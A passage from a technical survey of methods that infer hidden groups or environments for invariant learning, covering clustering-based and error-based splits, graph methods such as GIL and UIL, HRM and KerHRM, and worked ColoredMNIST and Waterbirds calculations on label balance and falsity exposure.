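Recent methods often still use features to find conflicting examples, but without k-means. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compute the mean feature vector of each class in a trained ERM model. They split each class into examples closest to their own class's mean and examples closer to another's. In Sohoni and colleagues' two-feature example, this rule would pick out the rare subgroups because they lie nearer to the other class.

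Li and colleagues derive a condition under which the rule works perfectly. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and so is the spurious attribute $a$, which equals $y$ with probability $\rho$. An example has the features

$$x = (Ba,\ y,\ \delta)$$

where $B$ is the strength of the spurious feature relative to the invariant one and $\delta$ is noise that is unrelated to the label. The mean of class $y$ is $((2\rho - 1)By,\ y,\ 0)$. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's mean from the squared distance to an example's own class mean gives

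$$d = -4\left(1 + (2\rho - 1)B^2 a y\right)$$

For an ordinary example, $ay = 1$, so $d$ is negative and the example is closer to its own class. For a conflicting example, $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive only if $(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$. When the spurious attribute matches the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, $B$ must exceed 1.05. The threshold rises to 1.20 at 85%, as in ColoredMNIST, and to 2.24 at 60%. If $B$ is below the threshold, every example is closer to its own class, so the rule finds no conflicting examples.

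For each class, the method then takes the equally weighted average of the two parts' means to estimate where the class would be centred without the spurious correlation. It rescales the features to bring examples closer to these centres and retrains the last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for group DRO with true group labels.

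When Li and colleagues replaced the two parts of each class with random examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0%, so the split itself was important. But they learned the rescaling from validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set divides each class evenly between the backgrounds, which probably makes the task easier than with training images alone. Their ERM baseline is also about nine points higher than Sohoni and colleagues', so the gains over GEORGE are hard to judge.

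In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) group examples directly by a classifier's errors and compare the results with GEORGE. They train a classifier, split each class into examples it gets right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), and train a new output for each part. They can repeat the split to form a tree. The final model outputs a predicted class and a branch for each image.

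Suppose the first classifier follows the spurious feature except in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. It is then wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary examples and on a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of the conflicting ones. The share of conflicting examples among its errors is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, conflicting examples make up 72% of the errors, although they are only 5% of all examples. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, their share of the errors falls to about 17%, so the errors quickly become less informative as the classifier relies less on the spurious feature.

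In the experiments, the hard branches contained 82% of the landbirds on water, 74% of the waterbirds on land and 73% of the blond men. But the easy landbird branch contained 92% of the landbirds on land. At those rates, as many as 270 of those birds in the training set could end up in the hard branch, compared with about 150 landbirds on water. Garg and colleagues warn that a large group can in this way outnumber the rare one.

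Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE in Sohoni and colleagues' experiments with ERM features. ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction, reached 92.5% and 84.4%. With pretrained features, GEORGE reached 87.3% on CelebA, slightly more than either newer method.

GEORGE also did better than the tree on two digit datasets, scoring 95.7% against 93.7% on U-MNIST and 76.4% against 72.9% on a five-class version of ColoredMNIST. In this version of ColoredMNIST, colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images, and ERM's worst-group accuracy is 0%. So clustering a classifier's features remains competitive even when the classifier relies almost entirely on the spurious feature.

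On ISIC, no method did much better than ERM. For lesions that needed a biopsy, the AUROC was 0.875 for ERM, 0.876 for GEORGE, 0.878 for ExMap and 0.880 for the tree. The tree put 99.7% of benign images with a patch in the easy branch, but only 47% of benign images without a patch in the hard branch.

### When the features do not separate

All these methods need a reference model that relies on the spurious feature. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, distinguish "malignant" biases, which are easier to learn than the task, from "benign" ones, which are harder to learn and so ignored by the model. They reduce a trained network's features with PCA and cluster them with k-means. On a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds, which are easy to learn, the features clustered by background colour rather than by digit. There is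 no reason to expect features to cluster by a benign bias.

An ignored bias might seem harmless, since the model is already robust to it. But the clusters may then follow an invariant feature, and methods that look for conflicting examples can do damage. Suppose Le and colleagues' procedure received clusters of ColoredMNIST that followed shape instead of colour. The less common class in each cluster would consist of the 25% of examples whose label disagrees with their shape. The pooled frequencies give the following environments:

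| Clusters follow | Environment | Colour matches label | Shape matches label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Conflict set | 0% | 75% |
| Colour | Balanced set | 50% | 75% |
| Shape | Conflict set | 85% | 0% |
| Shape | Balanced set | 85% | 50% |

If the clusters follow shape, the relation between colour and the label stays the same across clusters. IRM would therefore tend to keep colour and discard shape, and a model that relied on colour would score about 10% on the test set. The approach of Le and colleagues avoids the need to stop training early, but it still depends on the reference model having learned the spurious feature more strongly than the invariant one, although they say it places no restrictions on that model. The purities at an 80% colour match suggest that the approach can fail gradually, with clusters that partly follow colour and partly follow the label.

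A model can also rely on the spurious feature without this showing in its later training errors. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* finds that the network's early outputs separate ordinary from conflicting examples, but the training errors disappear once the network has memorised a small conflicting group. Features from the second-to-last layer may stay separated for longer than the outputs, as they did on ColoredMNIST. On Waterbirds, however, the strongly regularised network had the better silhouette score in Sohoni and colleagues' experiments.

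The network's architecture also affects how well its features separate subgroups. Sohoni and colleagues compared two networks on U-MNIST with the same task and the same hidden subgroups, and found that the features of a small convolutional network separated the digits within a class well, while those of a fully connected network separated them much less.

Wrong labels are a further problem because a mislabelled image looks like a conflicting one. It lies among images of another class, and a classifier that has not memorised it will get it wrong. When Sohoni and colleagues added wrong labels and discarded very small clusters, GEORGE still beat ERM by 3 points on U-MNIST and 4 on ISIC, as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subgroup had examples. They did not try this on Waterbirds, where even a small share of wrong labels would outnumber the waterbirds on land, which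 make up only about 1% of the training set.

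## Can clustering be confined to the features that are not causal?

Most of the methods so far cluster features that mix spurious and invariant information, so k-means can group examples by either. Another approach first splits the representation into two parts, one meant to hold the features that determine the label and the other meant to hold whatever changes with the environment. K-means then runs only on the environmental part.

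### Splitting graphs

Much of this work concerns graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Graphs suit the approach because a small part of a graph can determine its label. A –COOH group, for example, makes a molecule acidic.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed an early method of this kind, called GIL. It has four steps:

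1. A graph neural network (GNN), which computes a representation of each node from its neighbours, gives every edge a score.
2. The edges with the highest scores, up to a fixed percentage, form the invariant subgraph. The remaining edges form the variant subgraph.
3. A separate GNN turns each variant subgraph into a vector, and k-means groups these vectors into two to four clusters.
4. Another GNN predicts the label from the invariant subgraph alone. A penalty on the variance of the loss gradients across clusters discourages it from using anything unstable.

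*Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) describes inferring environments from the variant subgraph as a frequent choice in graph learning.

In *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, Sui, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the k-means step but use the clusters differently. Their method, UIL, gives each node and edge a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1. The node or edge has weight $m$ in the stable part of the graph and weight $1-m$ in the environmental part. An encoder turns the two parts of graph $i$ into vectors $h^{\text{st}}_i$ and $h^{\text{en}}_i$, and k-means clusters the environmental vectors.

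The labels enter the training loss in three places. The term $L_{\text{suf}}$ trains the model to predict the label from the stable part, and also controls how much of the graph that part may contain. The term $L_{\text{sem}}$ combines each stable part with the environmental parts of all $n$ graphs in a batch:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell\left(w(h^{\text{st}}_i + h^{\text{en}}_j),\, y_i\right)$$

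The correct label is always that of the graph that supplied the stable part, so a classifier that relied on the environmental part would often be wrong.

The last term compares the structure of the stable parts. For each class $y$ and cluster $a$, UIL estimates a graphon, which gives the probability of an edge between any two node positions. It stores the graphon as a matrix $W^y_a$ and penalises differences between clusters:

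$$L_{\text{str}} = \sum_{y} \sum_{a,\,b} \lVert W^y_a - W^y_b \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The full loss is $L_{\text{suf}} + \alpha L_{\text{str}} + \beta L_{\text{sem}}$, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The cluster numbers appear only in $L_{\text{str}}$, so UIL, unlike GIL, doesn't use them to compare prediction errors between environments.

### What UIL's results owe to the clusters

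Sui and colleagues tested UIL on artificial graphs (Motif), coloured digits converted to graphs (CMNIST) and two sets of molecules. The table gives accuracy for Motif and CMNIST and AUROC for the molecules, all in percent. "Scaffold" means that the test and training molecules have different frameworks.

| Dataset and shift | ERM | Best other method | UIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 81.4 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
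| Motif, size | 70.8 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| CMNIST, colour | 28.6 | 33.2 | 35.7 |
| Molhiv, scaffold | 72.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| Molhiv, size | 63.3 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| Molbbbp, scaffold | 68.1 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Molbbbp, size | 78.3 | 79.5 | 80.3 |

UIL did best on every row, averaging 70.9 against 66.8 for the best single competitor. Some of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. On Motif with a size shift, for example, UIL's standard deviation was 4.8 points. The comparison also leaves out GIL, the closest earlier method.

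The ablations give only indirect evidence about the clusters. The clusters affect the model only through $L_{\text{str}}$, and removing that term lowered performance, sometimes below ERM. It also increased the average distance between the stable graphons from 4.65 to 7.27, compared with 2.20 for the true stable subgraphs. But Sui and colleagues did not replace k-means with a random split, and the number of clusters made little difference.

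Their theoretical argument does not depend on good clusters either. It concerns irrelevant edges that appear with the same probability $p$ in every training environment. Two estimated graphons then differ only by sampling noise, whose variance grows with $p$, so reducing the difference pushes $p$ towards zero. The same reasoning would apply to two random halves of a class, so the graphon loss might help mainly by favouring regular structures, whichever graphs k-means groups together.

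### Clustering by the relation to the label

Even with a perfect split, k-means still ignores how the environmental part relates to the label. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, cluster by this relation instead. Their method, HRM, assumes that each environment $j$ has its own function $f_j$ for predicting the label from the varying features $\psi$. It fits all the functions together:

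$$\min_{f,\,q} \ -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(y_i;\, f_j(\psi_i),\, \sigma^2\right)$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of examples in cluster $j$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian density centred on the prediction $f_j(\psi_i)$ with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting alternates between assigning examples to the functions that predict their labels well and refitting each function to its examples.

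Suppose two groups of equal size both have a varying feature with values −2, −1, 1 and 2, in equal proportions. The label equals the feature in group A and its negative in group B. Both groups have the same feature values, so k-means with K = 2 can't separate the groups and instead splits the data at zero. Each cluster then contains half of each group, and the feature has no linear relation to the label in either cluster. Adding the label as a second coordinate doesn't help, because the eight points form a cross and k-means splits it through the middle.

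HRM can represent the groups with the functions $f_1(\psi) = \psi$ and $f_2(\psi) = -\psi$. An example with feature 2 and label 2 has an error of 0 under $f_1$ and 4 under $f_2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and equal shares, it belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.9997. For an example with feature 1 and label 1, the probability is 0.88. An example with feature 0 fits both functions equally well.

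Such clusters can be more useful than recorded environments. Liu and colleagues describe photographs of cats and dogs with two spurious features, the background (water or grass) and the photographer's signature. In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the signature that goes with cats differs between the two. Comparing the environments therefore reveals that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. Splitting each environment into its 90% majority and 10% minority would reveal that both are spurious.

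### The circular dependency

HRM needs to know which features vary before it can cluster by them, but it needs environments to find out which features vary. Liu and colleagues call this a "circular dependency". They deal with it by alternating three steps:

1. Cluster the examples using the current varying features $\psi$. In the first round, $\psi$ contains all the features.
2. Learn a predictor and a mask $m$ that selects its input features. The loss includes a penalty for gradients that differ between clusters and a cost for each selected feature.
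3. Set $\psi = (1-m) \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, and return to step 1.

The sparsity penalty in step 2 matters because the next clustering leaves out any feature that the predictor keeps. Without the penalty, the mask could keep features that add little to the prediction. But the penalty favours small sets of features whether or not they are invariant, so whether the first round moves towards invariant features still depends on the first clusters.

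In ColoredMNIST, those clusters could be based on colour, shape or neither if $\sigma$ is very small, K = 2 and the functions can take any form. With labels, colours and shapes coded as 1 or −1, one function could predict the label that the colour suggests and the other its opposite. Together they fit every digit exactly, with 85% of the digits in one cluster and 15% in the other. A pair based on shape also fits every digit exactly, with shares of 75% and 25%. So does a pair in which one function always predicts 1 and the other always predicts −1, with shares of 50% each.

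All three pairs fit perfectly, so the objective differs between them only through the shares $q_j$. Apart from a constant, it equals $-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$, which is 0.42 for colour, 0.56 for shape and 0.69 for the label. Colour gives the lowest value because it is the better predictor in the pooled data, so the clusters are the digits that a colour classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

Like the methods that use a classifier's errors, HRM works in this idealised case only if the spurious feature is stronger than the causal one. If ColoredMNIST had 10% of its labels flipped instead of 25%, with the colour match still at 85%, shape would give the lowest value, and invariant learning would then treat shape as unstable.

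The graph methods face a similar risk. If the mask puts a spurious structure in the stable part, the structure that determines the label can end up in the environmental part. K-means may then group the graphs by class, which makes the clusters useless for an invariance penalty. GIL's fixed percentage of edges and UIL's learned ratio limit the size of the stable part but don't determine what goes into it. UIL's $L_{\text{sem}}$ does influence what goes into it, but a spurious structure already in the stable part keeps its own label when UIL mixes the graphs.

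Chen, Bian and Zhou (2023) prove in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* that, for graphs, generating environment information cannot identify the invariant features without additional assumptions. Their method, GALA, adds an assistant model that must be sensitive to changes of environment, so part of the problem becomes finding a suitable assistant.

Liu and colleagues prove that the two halves of HRM are compatible. Under their assumptions, sufficiently varied environments lead to the right invariant features. Given those features, some split of the data both minimises the clustering objective and exposes all the varying features. So a correct solution exists, but the proof doesn't show that alternating between the two halves reaches it from an arbitrary start. They acknowledge that their clustering algorithm has no convergence guarantee.

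### From raw features to networks

HRM's mask works only if each input feature is either invariant or varying. The pixels of a coloured digit do not separate this way, because each pixel carries information about both colour and shape. A learned representation could separate colour from shape, but training an invariant network gradually discards the varying features, which leaves fewer of them for each new round of clustering.

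Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, avoid this loss with features that stay fixed. For each example, they compute how the network's output would change with each of its weights at the start of training. These gradients are called neural tangent features, and a linear model on them approximates the network. The method, KerHRM, reduces them to a vector $z_i$ with 10 to 25 dimensions and learns an invariant direction $\theta$. It then removes that direction before clustering:

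$$\psi_i = z_i - \frac{\langle z_i, \theta \rangle}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2}\, \theta$$

The original vector $z_i$ remains available, so a later round can remove a better direction. KerHRM also trains the network itself to follow $\theta$.

In a regression experiment, Liu and colleagues mixed the invariant and varying features with a random rotation. HRM's mean error rose from 3.90 to 4.80, while KerHRM's fell slightly, from 3.66 to 3.38. This fits the explanation that HRM needs separate input features and KerHRM does not.

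### Do the clusters matter?

Both papers compare the full alternation with a single round, in which the clustering uses all the features:

| Experiment | Measure | One round | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, biased selection | Mean error | 0.488 | 0.449 |
| HRM, varying feature caused by the label | Error in the most distant test environment | 1.430 | 0.320 |
| KerHRM, artificial classification | Test accuracy | 61.9% | 69.3% |
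| KerHRM, ColoredMNIST | Test accuracy | 29.6% | 64.8% |

In the second row, a single round was worse than ERM, whose error was 0.689. The first clusters can therefore increase error, and repeating the process can correct them. On ColoredMNIST, test accuracy rose as the clusters came to differ more in how colour related to the label, which suggests that better clusters caused at least part of the gain. However, the full method also retrains the predictor several times, and neither paper tests the same number of rounds with random clusters.

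KerHRM does not need the exact number of environments. In an artificial task with two true environments, accuracy stayed between 66.8% and 69.8% when the number of clusters, K, was set from 2 to 5. Liu and colleagues found that a K far from the true number mainly slowed the clustering.

The starting point can matter more. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), Huang, Liao and colleagues ran KerHRM on ColoredMNIST with ten random seeds. Its accuracy with the usual colours reversed averaged 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The best five runs averaged 66.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. In some runs on another dataset, accuracy hardly improved from one round to the next, so the alternation does not reliably escape a bad start.

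Their own method, EDNIL, replaces HRM's separate functions with several outputs of one network. Each example goes to the output that predicts its label best, and the invariant predictor again influences the next split. EDNIL needs a further rule to keep the environments independent of the label, because otherwise one output could always predict 1 and another always 0. EDNIL lacks HRM's shares $q_j$, which penalized this solution in the ColoredMNIST calculation.

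Removing parts of EDNIL gives clearer evidence that the split matters. Huang and colleagues used income records in which race and sex predict income during training and the relation reverses at test. The full method reached 77.5% accuracy. Without the independence rule, the environments followed the label and accuracy fell to 41.3%, almost the same as ERM's 40.7%, so nearly all the benefit of invariant learning was lost. Removing feedback from the invariant predictor had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy to 72.5%.

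### Criticism of inferred environments on graphs

In *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) doubt that environment inference can be made reliable for node classification, where the model labels individual nodes of one large graph, such as papers in a citation network. They criticise INL, a node-level method from the group that developed GIL, because its environments depend on an estimate of each node's invariant neighbourhood, so a poor estimate could spoil them. They also object that the user must choose the number of environments, and that EERM, which generates environments by making losses vary as much as possible, can be unstable.

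Wang and colleagues' main theorem identifies a problem that correct environments would not solve. Suppose a node's label depends on features up to $k$ steps away, but the network collects information from a different number of steps. The best weight for the invariant feature can then differ between environments, because the connections between nodes differ. IRM therefore rejects a predictor that uses only the invariant feature. The theorem also proves that IRM and V-REx have solutions that use spurious features. It covers node classification and does not apply to GIL or UIL, which classify whole graphs.

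Their remedy brings together the representations of same-class nodes from different environments. A version called CIA-LRA works without environment labels. It compares nearby nodes of the same class and gives more weight to pairs whose neighbours from other classes differ. With one type of GNN, CIA-LRA averaged 61.9% under shifts in the inputs, compared with 59.7% for the version that uses environment labels and 57.7% for ERM. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) also aims to move beyond explicit models of the environment, but for whole graphs.

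UIL appeared after this criticism and does not address it directly, though its graphon loss compares graphs of the same class across clusters, the kind of constraint Wang and colleagues find missing from IRM and V-REx. But UIL still gets those clusters from an estimated split, so the objection to INL's environments also applies to UIL.

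## What kind of split exposes a spurious feature, and do clusters provide it?

If k-means split ColoredMNIST perfectly by its spurious feature, colour, one cluster would contain all the red digits and the other all the green ones. Le and colleagues obtained clusters close to this. With these clusters as environments, IRM would still learn to rely on colour, because separating the colours does not make colour's relation to the label differ between environments.

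### Two requirements for a split

Lin and colleagues express what a split must do in terms of conditional entropy. $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $A$ is known. It equals the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier using only $A$ can reach. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features, $X_s$ a spurious feature, and $E$ the part of the split that an example belongs to. The requirements are

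$$H(Y \mid X_v, E) = H(Y \mid X_v), \qquad H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, E) \geq \delta > 0$$

The equation means that P(label | invariant features) is the same in every part, so knowing which part an example is in does not improve a prediction based on those features. It does improve a prediction based on the spurious feature, because the inequality means that P(label | spurious feature) differs between parts.

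Lin and colleagues derived these requirements for ZIN, a method that searches for a split using extra information such as the time or place of each example. ZIN can choose any split this information allows, so every such split must satisfy the equation, and for each spurious feature at least one must satisfy the inequality. K-means produces a single split, which must satisfy both.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the requirements are necessary and sufficient. If the equation fails, their method leaves out some invariant features. If the inequality fails for some spurious feature, the method keeps that feature because it improves the predictions without incurring a penalty.

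### Three splits of ColoredMNIST

We can test three splits using the pooled frequencies from the first section. "High" digits are 5 to 9, which usually have label 1, and red is the colour that usually goes with label 1. The figures below are calculated from those frequencies and are not experimental results. Each "drop" is the reduction in uncertainty about the label when we learn which part of the split a digit is in, measured in the same units as the cross-entropy loss. A good split has a drop of zero for shape and a positive drop for colour.

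| Split | Chance that a high digit has label 1 | Chance that a red digit has label 1 | Drop for shape | Drop for colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded environments | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.90 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.010 |
| By colour | 0.944 and 0.346 | 0.85 (red cluster only) | 0.208 | 0 |
| By whether colour matches the label | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.423 |

The recorded environments meet both requirements, though the drop for colour is small.

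The split by colour meets neither condition. In the red cluster, a high digit has label 1 with probability 0.6375/(0.6375 + 0.0375) = 0.944. In the green cluster, the probability is 0.1125/(0.1125 + 0.2125) = 0.346. The relation between shape and label therefore looks unstable, although shape is the invariant feature. Each cluster contains only one colour, so once the colour is known, the cluster gives no further information about the label.

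A classifier that uses both shape and colour does not have this problem. Its probabilities already account for colour, so they are right in both clusters, and no other classifier can beat it in either one. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and its loss is 0.35, compared with 0.56 for shape alone. IRM will select it, as ERM would. When shape and colour disagree, this classifier follows colour, so its accuracy on the usual test set would be about 10%.

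The practical penalty, IRMv1, cannot detect that shape looks unstable. The shape classifier is right for 75% of the digits in each cluster, which matches its confidence. Its probability of label 1 is too low for both high and low red digits, but these errors cancel because IRMv1 rescales all the scores together. The penalty is zero for the shape classifier, the colour classifier and the combined one, so the choice between them depends only on the average loss.

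V-REx does not expose the spurious feature either. Because red and green play symmetrical roles, each of the three classifiers has the same loss in both clusters, so the variance that V-REx penalises is zero.

The third split puts the 85% of digits whose colour matches their label in one part and the 15% whose colour doesn't match in the other. Shape matches the label for 75% of the digits in each part, as calculated earlier for Le and colleagues' method. Creager and colleagues prove that this split violates invariance as strongly as possible for a classifier that uses only colour. They measure the violation by the average difference in P(label | colour) between the environments, which is 0.1 for the recorded environments and 1, the maximum, for this split. With the same frequencies as before, the IRMv1 penalty on the colour classifier rises from about 0.015 to 2.24.

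### Why clusters of inputs cannot expose a spurious feature

The colour split fails for a reason that applies to any number of clusters and any choice of features. Suppose the cluster is a function of the input, $E = g(X)$, as it is when a fixed network extracts the features and k-means assigns each input to the nearest centre. Then, for any input $x$,

$$P(Y = y \mid X = x, E = g(x)) = \frac{P(Y = y,\ X = x,\ E = g(x))}{P(X = x,\ E = g(x))} = \frac{P(Y = y,\ X = x)}{P(X = x)} = P(Y = y \mid X = x)$$

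The second step holds because every example with input $x$ is in cluster $g(x)$, so conditioning on the cluster as well as on $x$ adds no information. Averaging over the labels gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, E] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$.

The predictor $P(Y \mid X)$, which uses everything in the input, therefore has the lowest possible loss in every cluster. This means it satisfies IRM's constraint and solves the IRM problem. ERM also learns this predictor, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The argument also holds for soft and random assignments, as long as the assignment is independent of the label given the input.

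*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves a closely related result for recorded environments. If $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ is the same in all environments (covariate shift), ERM and IRM reach the same solution as the data grow, and they need similar amounts of data to do so. That solution is correct in the paper's setting because the assumption also covers the test environment, but it fails in ColoredMNIST, where the colours reverse at test time and change $P(Y \mid X)$.

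The calculation also shows which assumption in Lin and colleagues' proof would fail for such clusters. They assume that if a spurious feature is unstable across the parts, adding another feature cannot remove the instability. When the clusters are computed from the input, adding the rest of the input always removes it.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues supports the argument. In their simulated data, the invariant feature matches the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature matches it 99.9% of the time in one half of a map and 80% in the other. They let ZIN learn a split from different kinds of information and measured accuracy in the worst of four test environments:

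| Information used for the split | Worst test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 16.6 |
| Location on the map | 77.3 |
| Map coordinate unrelated to the shift | 16.8 |
| Input features | 26.0 |
| Input features and label | 58.9 |

Training on a split learned from the input features did only about 9 points better than ERM, while training on a split by location did about 61 points better. The small gain may come from limits of the networks and training procedure, since the proof assumes a model that can represent $P(Y \mid X)$ exactly.

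GIL's k-means clusters are also a function of the input. Chen, Bian and Zhou found that GIL failed to infer faithful environments on graphs and did worse than ERM.

V-REx does not always ignore clusters that depend only on the input, because it compares losses and some clusters are harder to predict than others. Suppose we split ColoredMNIST by whether a digit's shape and colour point to the same label. The combined classifier has a loss of 0.21 where they agree and 0.65 where they disagree, so V-REx penalises it. But the shape classifier has losses of 0.35 and 1.01, so V-REx penalises it more than either the combined classifier or the colour classifier. This fits the finding in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that V-REx performs poorly when the amount of label noise varies between environments.

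The proof has a gap when k-means runs on the examples that trained the network. A network that has memorised its training labels can encode them in its features, including labels that are wrong by chance. Clusters of those examples may then depend on the label as well as the input. This could help or hurt, depending on how the label affects the split.

### Label balance

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, identify the property of colour clusters that makes shape look unstable. They assume that the invariant and spurious features are independent once the label is known, as they are in ColoredMNIST. If a split depends only on the spurious feature and the label, Bayes' rule then gives

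$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X_v, E)}{P(Y=0 \mid X_v, E)} = \frac{P(X_v \mid Y=1)}{P(X_v \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid E)}{P(Y=0 \mid E)}$$

The first factor on the right is the same in every part, and the second is the ratio of the two labels in part $E$. For high digits, the first factor is 0.75/0.25 = 3. In the red cluster, the ratio of labels is 0.85/0.15, so the odds of label 1 are 3 × 0.85/0.15 = 17, which gives the probability of 0.944 in the table. In the green cluster, the odds are 3 × 0.15/0.85 ≈ 0.53, which gives 0.346. Shape looks unstable only because the clusters contain different shares of the labels.

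Chen and colleagues call the remedy label balance, which requires the same ratio of labels in every group. They prove that if groups based on the spurious feature and the label lack this balance, every predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint depends on the spurious feature.

The criterion matters for Waterbirds too. Using the group sizes that Creager and colleagues list, we can compare a perfect split by background with a split by whether background and bird match:

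| Part | Landbirds | Waterbirds | Share of waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | 3,498 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Water background | 184 | 1,057 | 85.2% |
| Background matches bird | 3,498 | 1,057 | 23.2% |
| Background does not match bird | 184 | 56 | 23.3% |

Suppose a feature of the bill is present in 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds, whatever the background. A bird with this feature is a waterbird with probability 0.23 in the land cluster and 0.99 in the water cluster, so the feature looks highly unstable. In both parts of the matching split, the probability is 0.85. A feature that identified every bird correctly would be stable under any split, because it would leave no uncertainty about the label, but a network still learning to recognise birds does not have such a feature.

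The theorem covers only groups computed from the spurious feature and the label. Recorded environments can differ in label balance. For example, one collection of digits could contain more high digits than another, and so more examples with label 1, even if P(label | shape) is the same in both.

### Falsity exposure

Chen and colleagues' other criterion is falsity exposure. It requires that a function of the spurious features be useless for predicting the label if its relation to the label is the same in every group. They prove that if such a function does help predict the label, the best predictor under the invariance constraint will use it alongside the invariant features.

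By their reasoning, pure colour clusters pass this criterion, because colour cannot predict the label within a single-colour cluster and the share of label 1 differs between the clusters. They fail only on label balance. The same clusters fail Lin and colleagues' inequality because no colour occurs in both of them, but IRM ends up using colour whichever criterion is applied.

Impure colour clusters are no better than pure ones. Suppose 10% of the digits land in the wrong colour cluster, for reasons unrelated to shape or label. Both clusters now contain both colours, and a red digit has label 1 with probability 0.85 in each. Colour looks perfectly stable, so these clusters also fail falsity exposure. Shape still looks unstable, because P(label 1 | high digit) is 0.91 in one cluster and 0.46 in the other.

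Chen and colleagues prove that splitting ColoredMNIST by whether colour matches the label meets both criteria, but this split can fail when the data contain two spurious features. They construct such a case, PC-MNIST, by adding a black patch to one of two corners of the ColoredMNIST images. In training, colour matches the label in 90% of images and the patch's position matches it in 70%. In the test data, neither is related to the label. Because colour is the stronger feature, a classifier that uses both predicts from colour whenever they disagree, so splitting the data by its errors separates images only by whether colour matches the label. The patch's position matches the label in 70% of each part, so it looks invariant.

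### Testing the criteria

Chen and colleagues designed a method, SCILL, to meet both criteria. It has two steps:

1. Sort the examples by the output of a reference model and keep splitting them into groups until the output hardly predicts the label within any group.
2. In group $g$, give each example with label $y$ the weight $P(Y=y) / P(Y=y \mid g)$, so that all groups have the same balance of labels.

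The groups in step 1 depend only on the input, because the reference model's output does. If the function-of-input argument holds, IRM without the weights should therefore do no better than ERM. The table gives test accuracy on PC-MNIST in percent. A model that uses only shape can reach 75%. "Training-like" and "test-like" describe the validation data that Chen and colleagues used to choose the settings.

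| Method | Training-like validation | Test-like validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6 | 54.5 |
| EIIL with IRM | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| SCILL with IRM, without label weights | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| SCILL with IRM | 62.5 | 67.5 |

SCILL without weights did about as well as ERM under both ways of choosing the settings, as the argument implies. Adding the weights raised accuracy by 11.5 points under one and 14 under the other. The pattern was similar on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another and can use shared words as a shortcut. On test sentences where this shortcut fails, accuracy was 64.9% for ERM, 64.3% for SCILL without weights and 69.1% for the full method.

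Another comparison points to label balance as the cause. PGI, an alternative to the IRM penalty, compares predictions between groups separately for each label, so the share of each label matters much less. With PGI and test-like validation data, SCILL reached 66.8% on PC-MNIST without the weights and 67.3% with them.

The evidence for falsity exposure is less clear. Chen and colleagues also trained IRM on an exact split by whether colour matches the label, and accuracy was 50.7% when they chose models using training-like validation data. They attribute this to the split not exposing the patch. But shape matches the label in 75% of images and the patch in only 70%, so an ideal classifier using both would follow shape whenever they disagree and still reach 75%. The chosen models had about 90% accuracy on the training-like data, more than shape and patch alone allow, so they were still using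 colour. Training-like validation data favour such models. With test-like validation data, the same split reached 63.9%, compared with 70.2% for SCILL using an exact model of the spurious features, so exposing the patch may account for part of the remaining gap.

### Completing the split with the label

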